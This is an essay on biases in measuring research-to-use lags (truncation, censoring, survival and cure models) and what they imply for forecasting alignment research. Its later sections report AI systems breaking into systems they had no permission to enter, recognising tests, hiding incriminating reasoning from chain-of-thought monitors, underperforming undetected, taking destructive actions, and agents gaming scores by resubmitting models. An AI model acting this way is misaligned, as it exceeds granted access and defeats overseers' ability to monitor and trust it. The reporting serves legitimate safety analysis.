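Project Hindsight traced 20 American weapon systems back to the research behind them. Its final report, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project Hindsight* (1969), admitted that "only successes were studied" and that it couldn't promise success to anyone who copied the management it had found. But it also assumed that other styles of management had failed at least slightly more often, because they had produced fewer of the results used in weapons. That doesn't follow, because if the armed forces ran most of their research in one way, most successes would come from it even if it failed more often than the alternatives.

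The authors left out failures because they considered failure very hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service but was a rich source of technology for other projects. Disproving a hypothesis can also be as valuable as proving one. They suggested that only inconclusive research might count as failure, but thought their teams had no way to tell it from unfinished research.

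The Navaho missile is a good argument against treating a cancelled weapon as failed research, but a weaker one against tracking research forward from the time it was done. A team could have listed the research done in 1950, checked how much of it was in a weapon by 1965, and recorded the rest as "not used so far" without deciding whether it had failed.

### Censoring and truncation

A result marked "not used so far" is censored, meaning observation ended before anyone used it. Its lag is unknown, but it is at least as long as the time since publication. Data are truncated when such results are missing entirely. If 79 of 100 papers are still unused after 25 years, a list that includes all 100 and marks the 79 as unused is censored, while a list of only the 21 used papers is truncated, and its readers can't tell that the other 79 existed.

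*Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) illustrates truncation with people who had died of Covid-19 by 5 April 2020. Someone whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in less than 16 days. For someone who fell ill on 31 March, the limit was 5 days. The sample therefore makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it was, especially for the most recent patients.

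A 2025 survey of successful research can include a result from 2020 only if it paid off within five years, while a result from 1985 had 40 years to qualify. Average lags will therefore appear to shrink over time even if the true lags have not changed.

Ignoring truncation can lead to bad decisions. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an early 2020 estimate of the time between catching Covid-19 and developing symptoms. The average was 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one. Without the correction, a 10-day quarantine appeared long enough to cover 99 per cent of cases, but the corrected estimate showed that 14 days were needed.

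### One hundred results, 25 years later

Suppose researchers publish 100 results in the same year, and people will eventually use 30 of them. For those 30, the lag between publication and use follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, so any that are still unused have the same chance of being used in the coming year regardless of their age. An observer checks on the results 25 years after publication.

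share of the 30 already in use = 1 − e^(−25/20) = 71%, or about 21 results

average lag of those 21 = 20 − 25 × e^(−1.25)/(1 − e^(−1.25)) = about 10 years

The other nine useful results have lags longer than 25 years, averaging 45. An analyst who sees only the 21 successes will report an average lag of 10 years, half the true figure, and won't know about the 70 results that nobody will ever use.

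The consequences are worse for someone with a deadline. About 12 of the 100 results came into use within ten years, so the starting probability should be 12 per cent for a ten-year deadline. The analyst, dividing by 21 instead of 100, would put it at more than half. Waiting until all 30 useful results were in use would remove the truncation but lower the estimate only to about 40 per cent. In this example, leaving out the failures distorts the forecast more than leaving out the slow successes.

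The bias in the average lag grows if the field is expanding. Suppose the analyst takes every result that came into use this year and looks up when it was published. In a growing field, recent results outnumber old ones, so quick successes are overrepresented. If output has grown steadily at a rate g for a long time, and true lags are exponential with an average of 20 years, the average the analyst finds is

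1/(1/20 + g)

At 5 per cent growth the measured average lag is 10 years, and at 20 per cent it is 4. Charniga and colleagues similarly warn that ignoring truncation while epidemic cases are rising fast can make the average delay look up to 50 per cent too short. Measuring lags this way would be especially misleading in a young field such as alignment, because it has few old results and its slow successes haven't happened yet.

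### How lags come to look too long

Other habits push the estimate the opposite way. A writer who wants a striking story will pick the slowest success, and the story will be true but unrepresentative. Among the same 30 useful results, the longest lag would on average be about 80 years, or 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30), which is four times the mean lag of 20 years.

Tracing a device back to the research behind it has a similar effect, because a historian can always look for an earlier result. If a device depends on ten results whose ages are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 20 years, the oldest will average about 59 years old. If it depends on a hundred, the oldest will average about 104. Each of those results also built on earlier work, and tracing back through that work produced a measured lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram.

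The amount of earlier research that investigators find behind a technology depends on how hard they look. Two Hindsight teams separately traced the research behind the Mark 46 torpedo, and one found almost 40 per cent more research events than the other. Even the longer list was estimated to contain less than 70 per cent of the events a full search might have found.

Researchers who trace an innovation back to its origins must choose how far back to look, and that choice largely determines the lags they find. Hindsight concentrated on work done after the Second World War, so its lags could hardly exceed about 20 years. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that many important scientific advances fell outside that period, and that the study therefore supported no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research. Incomplete records can also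 shorten measured lags. Hindsight's teams relied on people searching old files and their own memories, and the team studying the Minuteman II missile found that government laboratories had often changed staff and lacked historical records.

Morris and colleagues suspected the same of medical records. They also complained that authors seldom report how widely lags vary. In one study they reviewed, the middle half of the lags ranged from 0 to 221 years.

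### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Some long lags are real. Citation researchers call a paper a "Sleeping Beauty" if it attracts little notice for years and then suddenly becomes popular. In *Sleeping Beauties in science*, van Raan (2004) searched about 20 million articles for them. Of roughly a million papers published in 1988, 48 averaged at most one citation a year for ten years and then received more than 20 in the next four.

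The longer a paper had gone unnoticed, the less likely it was to recover. In van Raan's fitted formula, doubling the period of neglect divides the number of papers that recover by about 6.5 (2^2.7), if the other quantities stay the same. Scientists had often told him that their uncited papers were ahead of their time, as Gregor Mendel's work on heredity was for 34 years. Very few of those scientists can have been right, at least over the ten years he allowed.

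Van Raan's most extreme case was a 1986 paper on supergravity by the physicist Larry Romans, which nobody else cited for ten years. Joseph Polchinski then rediscovered the phenomenon it described, and a colleague happened to remember the paper. If the colleague had forgotten it, van Raan might never have counted the paper.

Van Raan's data began in 1980 and he looked at periods of neglect of 5 to 10 years, so he could not have found a lag of half a century. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, used citations going back more than a century. They scored each paper by comparing its citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak year:

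B = sum over each year up to the peak of (line − citations)/max(1, citations)

Suppose a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so B is 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18, or 90. If the same peak came in year 20, B would be 190. A paper whose citations rose steadily would score 0.

Citations to the 15 highest-scoring papers took off 46 to 101 years after publication, with a median of 67. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data became popular in 2002. The 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete took off in 1994. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of delays with a long tail, and no natural boundary between such papers and ordinary ones.

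Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citation is a random process, a few papers might become popular late by luck, without anyone having overlooked their importance. Ke and colleagues tested a simple version of this by shuffling the citations among physics papers so that no paper was cited before it was published. The highest score after shuffling was 30, whereas one real physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722. This result doesn't rule out every random process, but it makes pure luck an unlikely explanation for the extreme cases.

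Many of the delays ended when researchers in another field found a use for the paper. About 80 per cent of the thousand highest-scoring papers received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. This fits evidence from patents that discoveries spread more slowly between domains than within them.

Citations are related to payoff but are not the same thing. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (2016) reports that more than half of the Sleeping Beauties in physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science were application-oriented. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) mentions earlier evidence that the lag for Sleeping Beauties cited in patents had been getting shorter. The lag may really have shortened, but truncation would produce the same trend. A fair test would give every paper the same number of years to be cited, for example by counting only patents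 filed within 15 years of publication.

Ke and colleagues' sample also consists of survivors. Their main database held about 35 million papers, and they analysed the 22 million with at least one citation. The other 36 per cent include both recent papers that haven't had time to be cited and old ones that nobody will ever cite. The study is therefore good evidence that very long lags exist, but it doesn't show how likely a neglected paper is to gain attention later.

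### Counting the results that are still waiting

The most direct remedy is to follow a cohort forward in time, as Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues did with 101 promising medical papers for about two decades. This requires a complete list drawn up without regard to what happened later, a fixed definition of what counts as use, and either a long wait or good archives.

The measured success rate also depends on which projects a study starts with. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* tracked whether medical research projects produced a published paper. It found that 31 per cent of the projects submitted for funding did, compared with 62 per cent of those that began and 74 per cent of those that finished. A study of only finished projects would have missed most of the failures.

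The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard tool when results have been observed for different lengths of time. Each time somebody first uses a result, the analyst takes all the results that were still unused and under observation just before, calculates the fraction that remained unused, and multiplies the running share of unused results by that fraction.

Suppose there are ten results. Three came into use, after 2, 6 and 10 years. The other seven are unused. Three of those are 4 years old, one is 8, and three are 15.

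| Years since publication | Unused and under observation | Put to use | Share still unused | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.90 × 5/6 = 0.75 | 25% |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 × 3/4 = 0.56 | 44% |

Dividing 3 by 10 would give 30 per cent, which is too low because four of the results haven't yet had ten years to pay off. The estimator counts those four only for as long as they were under observation. The final figure is still rough, since one more success in year 10 would have raised it to about 63 per cent.

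Shorter follow-up can make newer research look less productive. In an Italian programme of research on rare diseases, 80 per cent of the studies funded in 2005 had led to a publication by November 2015, compared with only 42 per cent of those funded in 2007. *Italian program for independent research on drugs* reports that the year of funding made no detectable difference once the analysis allowed for the shorter follow-up. With only about 20 studies in each group, the analysis could have missed a modest difference.

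The Kaplan–Meier estimator requires each result's publication date, the date of any use, and the date it was last checked. It also assumes that results whose follow-up ends early have the same prospects as those followed for longer, which is doubtful if a field's newest work differs in kind from its older work. A single curve can hide large differences within a group. In *Positive Outcomes Influence the Rate and Time to Publication*, the median time from completing a clinical trial to publishing it was 2.09 years for positive results and 3.21 years for negative ones.

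An analyst with data only on successes can still correct part of the truncation by working backwards from the longest lags, a method that Seaman and colleagues describe. Suppose it is 2020 and the data contain 20 successes published in 2000 and 30 published in 2010. Half of the older group took less than ten years, as did all of the newer group, which had only ten years to succeed. A simple count gives 40 of the 50 successes, or 80 per cent, with lags under ten years. But only the older group has had time for lags of 10 to 20 years, and half of its successes took less than ten, so 50 per cent is the better estimate. That estimate applies only to successes that arrive within 20 years. No calculation can recover how many results take longer or never find a use, because the data would look the same whatever the number was.

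### Separating "whether" from "when"

The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share of results in use by a certain age, but doesn't say how many of the rest will ever be used. A cure model estimates that as well. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and will never relapse. For research, the equivalent of the cured patients is the results that nobody will ever use. With exponential lags, the model is

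F(t) = p × (1 − e^(−t/m))

where p is the share of results that will ever be used and m is the average lag of those that are. In the example with 100 results, p is 0.30 and m is 20 years.

To estimate both numbers, the analyst needs a cohort old enough for the curve to have flattened, and has to assume a shape for the distribution of lags. Without a long follow-up, a cohort in which few results are useful looks almost the same as one in which all results are useful but take a long time to be used. The second column of the table below describes the 100 results. The third describes a cohort in which every result is eventually used, after 104 years on average.

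| Years since publication | In use if p = 0.30 and m = 20 | In use if p = 1 and m = 104 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12% | 9% |
| 25 | 21% | 21% |
| 50 | 28% | 38% |
| 100 | 30% | 62% |

An observer with 100 results and 25 years of data could not reliably distinguish these two models. The difference matters a great deal for setting funding policy over the next century, but very little for a ten-year forecast, where one model gives 12 per cent and the other 9. If the deadline falls within the period already observed, a plain forward cohort is enough.

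### Ranking the evidence

The table below ranks the kinds of evidence from least to most exposed to these biases. The ratings are judgements, and missing failures get the most weight in the ranking because they directly distort the estimated chance of success.

| Type of evidence | Missing failures (chance of success looks too high) | Missing slow successes (lag looks too short) | Favouring old ancestors or striking cases (lag looks too long) |
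|---|---|---|---|
| Forward cohorts, such as the 101 medical papers | Low, if the list starts early enough | Low | Low |
| Studies of research spending | Low | Moderate: effects beyond the longest lag allowed don't count | Low |
| Lists of open and settled conjectures | Moderate: forgotten problems are absent | Low | High: hard problems become famous |
| Papers cited in patents | High | High for recent papers | Moderate: patents go on citing old work |
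| Tracing back to a cut-off date, as in Hindsight | High | High | Low |
| Tracing back without a cut-off | High | Moderate | High |
| Famous single cases, such as Euler's theorem and RSA | Very high | High | Very high |

Errors in the last two columns pull in opposite directions, but nothing guarantees that they cancel. The first column has no such counterweight.

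## Whether alignment resembles these fields

The best evidence about lags comes from a cohort of medical papers followed forward in time. Using it to forecast alignment means assuming that alignment research is similar enough to past research to be grouped with it, which is the second premise of the argument from historical lags.

### The reference-class problem

Every project belongs to many classes at once, and its apparent chance of success depends on which one the forecaster picks. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Debate, for example, belongs to at least five classes whose lags people have measured:

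| Class that includes debate | What happened to earlier members |
|---|---|
| Mathematics written for a purpose | First use after 2, 4 and 28 years, in three well-known successes |
| Scientific papers that patents cite directly | 6.66 years to the patent application on average, across all fields |
| Recent academic findings that companies used | About 7 years to the first sale |
| Warning systems for aircraft | A few years for ground-proximity warning, about 30 for collision avoidance |
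| Promising proposals, followed forward (medicine) | 5 per cent licensed after roughly two decades |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. A narrow class for debate would be something like theoretical alignment research, but that class has hardly any finished cases. Wider classes have better statistics, but their members have less in common with debate.

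The advice also fails when a case belongs to two classes and nobody has data on their overlap. Suppose companies used 40 of 100 mathematical results within ten years, but only 10 of 200 safety proposals. If ten items are on both lists, companies could have used all ten or none, and both totals would still be correct. On the usual reading of Reichenbach, a forecaster can infer nothing about a new mathematical safety proposal, but Thorn argues in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* that some inference is still possible. Many people would put the proposal's chance of being used within ten years between 5 and 40 per cent, but the data don't rule out a higher or lower figure.

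Alan Hájek has argued that the reference class problem affects most theories of probability, including versions of the theory that probability is a degree of belief. Part of his answer is that a probability is always relative to something. We can consider the chance that debate pays off by 2036 given that it is mathematics, or given that it is a safety proposal. These are different quantities, and both figures can be correct. But someone deciding whether to fund debate still has to choose which to act on.

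*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for forecasters who make many predictions at once, although the same tools can't solve it for an individual case. Alignment has too few finished projects to benefit much from them. Researchers don't even agree on how hard alignment is. Chris Olah of Anthropic has drawn a scale of possible difficulty from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible.

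A forecaster can still ask what made past lags long or short, and check whether alignment has the same features.

### Features that suggest a shorter lag

Most alignment research is directed, since the people doing it already know what they want it for. Mathematics written for a purpose had shorter lags than other mathematics, but partly because those lags start only once someone has noticed a use. The fact that alignment research is directed is therefore weaker evidence that it will pay off quickly than the raw figures suggest.

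Researchers and the people who deploy AI systems often work for the same company, which probably matters more. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test for such behaviour. The test used very hard exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test equipment, which the model had no permission to enter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made substantial attacks on the forbidden equipment in 55.4 per cent of runs and that Astra made none. OpenAI published the results on September 3, less than two months after the break-in. An outside researcher with the same idea would have needed access to both models.

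In the medical cohort, too, ideas with an author in industry moved faster towards human trials, although companies may have joined the projects that already looked best. AI companies could be doing the same.

Only a few organisations need to adopt an alignment method, and each can do so in its next model. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that it usually aims to keep the document zero to three months ahead of its models' behaviour. It admits that training can lag behind, but a plan measured in months would be unusual in any of the industries covered so far.

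A company that runs a model on its own computers can also switch every user to a safer version at once, whereas a safer car design spreads only as old cars are replaced. Downloadable models are an exception because the developer can't recall the copies. These copies don't wear out as cars do, although people may stop using them when better models appear.

The last two features shorten only the adoption lag. They do nothing for a theorem that nobody has turned into a training method.

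### Features that suggest a longer lag, or no payoff

Alignment has no agreed test of success. Astra never attacked the forbidden equipment in OpenAI's test, but it did worse in one by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute simulated a hard hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, Astra attacked them in 2 of 500. OpenAI warns that a score of zero in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit.

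Models can also notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra for three days and found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. Critics of Anthropic's tests make related complaints. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argues that when a model passes every test for a property, people should conclude either that it has the property or that they needed better tests.

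Without a test for whether an alignment method works, nobody can make a company prove that it does, so the company can adopt it quickly. This shortens the time to first use. Doctors similarly adopted lidocaine for heart attacks without evidence that it worked. A short lag in alignment might therefore mean that companies quickly adopted a method that works, or that they adopted one without knowing whether it does.

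Alignment researchers also study systems that keep changing. To catch misbehaviour, OpenAI relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. But OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra can also do much harder tasks without writing any reasoning. The AI Security Institute's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The closest precedent is probably antibiotics, which stop working as bacteria evolve. Most studies of lags in other fields measure only the time to first use, so they don't show whether the result was still working ten years later.

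Some alignment work has to wait for models that don't exist yet, which leaves less time to do it before the deadline. Researchers can study today's models in the meantime, but the change in Astra's reasoning is a reason to doubt that every result will carry over to later models.

Commercial pressure could also keep a good method out of use. Debate, for instance, requires extra computing to run a second model and produce the arguments, and customers may see no difference in the answers. Training on human feedback did not face this problem, because it also made models more useful. However, OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, including for outside customers, even though it describes the computing cost as significant. It chose to do this after a public break-in, and for a model that it rated as its most dangerous yet at hacking, so a costly method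 may be less likely to be adopted in a year without such an incident.

The most worrying difference is that a failure of alignment may be invisible or impossible to recover from. Crashes led to rules on aircraft warning systems because everyone could see the wreckage. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. If a model did this unprompted, nobody would have a reason to adopt a better method. If the first visible failure were also a catastrophe, researchers would lose the chance to try, fail and try again, which produced most of the successes in other fields. So far, though, failures have been visible and recoverable, as the Hugging Face break-in was, and companies have responded to them within weeks.

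### How long alignment methods have taken so far

A few alignment methods are old enough to have lags of their own. The best documented is training on human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't easily define it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score, r, so that

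probability that a person prefers clip 1 = e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

If one clip scores a point more than another, people should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and with a three-point lead, about 95 per cent. The system was trained to earn high scores while people kept comparing new clips of its behaviour. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

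In most of these experiments, the researchers could check whether the method had worked because they also had the game's real score, but no such score exists for a chatbot.

OpenAI made language models trained on human feedback the default for its paying developers in January 2022, four years and seven months after Christiano and colleagues published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". Part of the delay was a wait for language models good enough to be worth training this way. The start date is debatable, since Christiano and colleagues cite 2011 work on learning from human ratings and say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as a 2012 paper. Counting from 2011, the lag is about 11 years. Other companies adopted the method quickly, and by the end of 2023 Google, Anthropic and Meta had all released models trained on human feedback.

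Constitutional AI replaces many of the human judgements. Developers write a list of principles, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them, and a model then judges which of two answers fits them better. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in December 2022, and Anthropic released its first Claude model three months later. Deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. OpenAI published that method in December 2024, about two weeks after it released o1, a model it had trained this way.

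Developers took longer to start using interpretability in release decisions. In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers showed that they could split the activity inside a small language model into thousands of parts, many with a recognisable meaning. In September 2025, the company used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, apparently the first such audit of a leading commercial model.

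| Method | Published | First known use in, or on, a released model | Lag | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 | 4 years 7 months | Anthropic and others still train on preferences |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | 3 months | In use, in a changed form |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | None: the model came first | OpenAI calls it helpful but incomplete |
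| Interpretability in audits | October 2023 | September 2025 | About 2 years | In use at Anthropic |
| Debate | May 2018 | None known | Over 8 years so far | Still under research |

The current status of several methods is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. Anthropic still trains its models towards the values in a constitution and scores them on how well they keep to it, but the constitution is now a long essay instead of a list of principles. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 generally endorses the document, with some reservations about the section on accepting correction. That section deals with a question close to the one Soares and colleagues posed in 2015.

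OpenAI includes deliberative alignment among techniques that "help, but they are not a complete solution", because a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. OpenAI describes teaching Astra to apply the Model Spec through many worked examples, but doesn't name the technique.

Anthropic now uses interpretability findings in its public reports about its models. In June 2026 it reported that its model Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability showed the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. An audit like this counts as a payoff only if its findings affect what the company trains or releases. OpenAI was still investigating methods that read a model's internal activity when it released Astra, so such audits may not have spread far beyond Anthropic.

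The four finished lags average about 1.7 years, far shorter than any in medicine or farming, but the average is nearly useless as a forecast. The record is truncated, since a method from 2024 could count as a success only if a company adopted it within two years. This alone could make the lags seem to shrink from almost five years to nothing. Companies also choose when to publish. If OpenAI's researchers worked on deliberative alignment for a year before describing it, the measured lag leaves out that year. The two shortest lags belong to methods that a company developed for its own models, and both methods build on human feedback or on models already trained with it.

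A fairer count would start from a list of proposals made at about the same time. In 2017 and 2018 researchers proposed four related ways to train AI systems on human judgement. Two were human feedback and debate. In the third, iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, and the next model learns to imitate the result. In the fourth, recursive reward modelling, models trained earlier help people judge the work of later ones. About eight years later, companies clearly use human feedback, and arguably a weak form of recursive reward modelling, since models now help to grade other models' answers. That makes F(8) one in four, or two in four if the weak form counts. With one success in four, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from under 1 per cent to about 81 per cent. Even this list probably omits forgotten proposals from those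 years.

### The case for keeping the historical prior

People who list the ways alignment is special are reasoning from the details of their own project, which Kahneman and Tversky warned against. Nearly every project looks special to the people working on it. Under Kahneman and Tversky's formula, such reasoning gets weight only if it has predicted well before, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting when alignment research will pay off. A forecaster who follows the formula should therefore stay close to the average for the reference class.

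The features that most clearly favour alignment also apply mainly to adoption, but most of the ideas in the medical cohort dropped out before that stage. Of the 101 promising ideas, 19 had at least one favourable trial and only 5 obtained a licence. If all 19 had gone straight into use, the success rate would have nearly quadrupled, but 82 ideas would still have gone unused.

Alignment's record is consistent with this. Human feedback succeeded, and debate has yet to pay off. The two quickest methods, like messenger-RNA vaccines, were quick because they extended something that already worked.

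### The case for discarding it

The argument against the historical prior is that it changes with the choice of reference class. Under one class, debate should have paid off within four years; under another, it has a 5 per cent chance of paying off in twenty. If the choice of class determines the answer, the forecast depends on the forecaster's judgement about which cases are similar, and the historical data make that judgement look more objective than it is. Kahneman and Tversky themselves doubted that useful reference classes exist for some novel products.

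Much of what made past lags long is also absent in alignment. Developers don't have to wait for a harvest, a seven-year series of clinical trials or the scrapping of old cars. Faster testing also weakens the calculation about the 101 medical ideas. Most of those ideas never reached a published trial in people, and scientists may not have picked the best ones to test. Trials in people are slow and expensive, but trying a new training method on a small model may take days. More alignment ideas should therefore be tested, especially if AI systems do part of the work, and some that would have been lost in medicine should survive.

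These points are strong reasons to discount the adoption lags, but weaker reasons to discount the rest of the prior. A forecaster has little reason to apply the 20-plus years it takes to replace a fleet of cars, or the 24-year peak in farming, to alignment. The finding that most promising ideas come to nothing is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on patients or harvests, and the four proposals from 2017 and 2018 are consistent with it. For methods that researchers can try on existing models, it is sensible to start by assuming a high failure rate and short lags for the successes. Quick adoption helps agent foundations much less, because the field has not yet produced a result that a company could adopt. The long lags of mathematics remain relevant to that work, including the 29 years between Dalenius's idea of privacy and a definition that people could use.

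## Whether AI systems that do research shorten the lag

People did nearly all the research behind the historical lags. AI systems now do some alignment research, and many copies can work at once, day and night. Vladimir_Nesov suggested that they could finish work that would take people decades. If so, the 29 years between Dalenius's idea of privacy and a workable definition may be a poor guide to how long agent foundations will take.

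### How much a partial speed-up is worth

AI can shorten only the parts of a lag that it works on. If it makes a share p of the lag s times as fast, the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the whole lag becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a 20-year lag consists of 16 years of research that AI can do and 4 years of something else, such as waiting for a regulator. If AI does the research ten times as fast, the 16 years become 1.6 and the whole lag falls to 5.6 years, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even if the research were instant, the lag would still be 4 years.

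| Share of a 20-year lag that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI 10 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 years | 11 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 12 years | 5.6 years | 4 years |
| 95% | 10.5 years | 2.9 years | 1 year |

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to organisations. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the bottleneck. The essay adds that even the most intelligent system would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. In alignment, p could be much larger than in medicine, because most experiments run on computers and companies can adopt a method quickly.

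The formula assumes that the remaining share takes no longer than before. That is optimistic if AI produces far more results than people can check.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned alignment research to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten common failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking (meeting the letter of a goal but not its purpose). Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers can already measure with public tests.

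Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier methods, wrote a short paper proposing one of its own, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on several tests by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The program combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve the model on even one test. The best methods closed 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy and 96 per cent for reward hacking, with the other failures in between. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen.

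For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, while the people earned $150. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

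The methods also made the trained models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points out of 100 in five of them. The test for lost ability had only 200 questions, so a method would usually fail it only if the drop exceeded about 11 to 13 points. A company would probably want to repair such a loss before releasing the model, which could delay the methods' adoption.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so the two models could differ more on others. Although this proof of concept isn't yet a payoff, it took less than three days, far less than any human-run project covered so far.

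In an earlier experiment, Anthropic tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and recovered 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. AI agents recovered 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

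Both experiments gave the agents a score to improve. Agent foundations has no such score, so a person has to judge whether a new definition of, say, a correctable AI system is any good. Agents can also cheat to raise a score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier result. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating, and people would take longer to catch an agent that was.

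Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than running the experiment. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

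### From faster tasks to a faster company

Anthropic also tracks how much of its own research Claude does, using an index described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where no person is involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. From its work records, including Slack messages, Anthropic estimated that 26 per cent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. It put none at AL5.

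The index measures who does the work, not how long it takes. A project Claude leads can still be slow if Claude spends most of the time waiting for somebody. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, an Anthropic study from October found that agents spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input. If the agent works for the other 20 per cent (p = 0.2), making it infinitely fast would finish a session only 1.25 times as fast.

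Employees can partly get round this by running several agents at once, but somebody still has to check the results. A Russian account of the same study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), reports that reading everything these sessions produced could take more than half the working week in some teams. The study used company records, surveys and 17 interviews rather than an experiment, so it can't separate the effects of AI from those of the company's rapid growth.

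Anthropic's code output has grown far more than the pace at which its models improve. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the models were improving 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as they had earlier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*.

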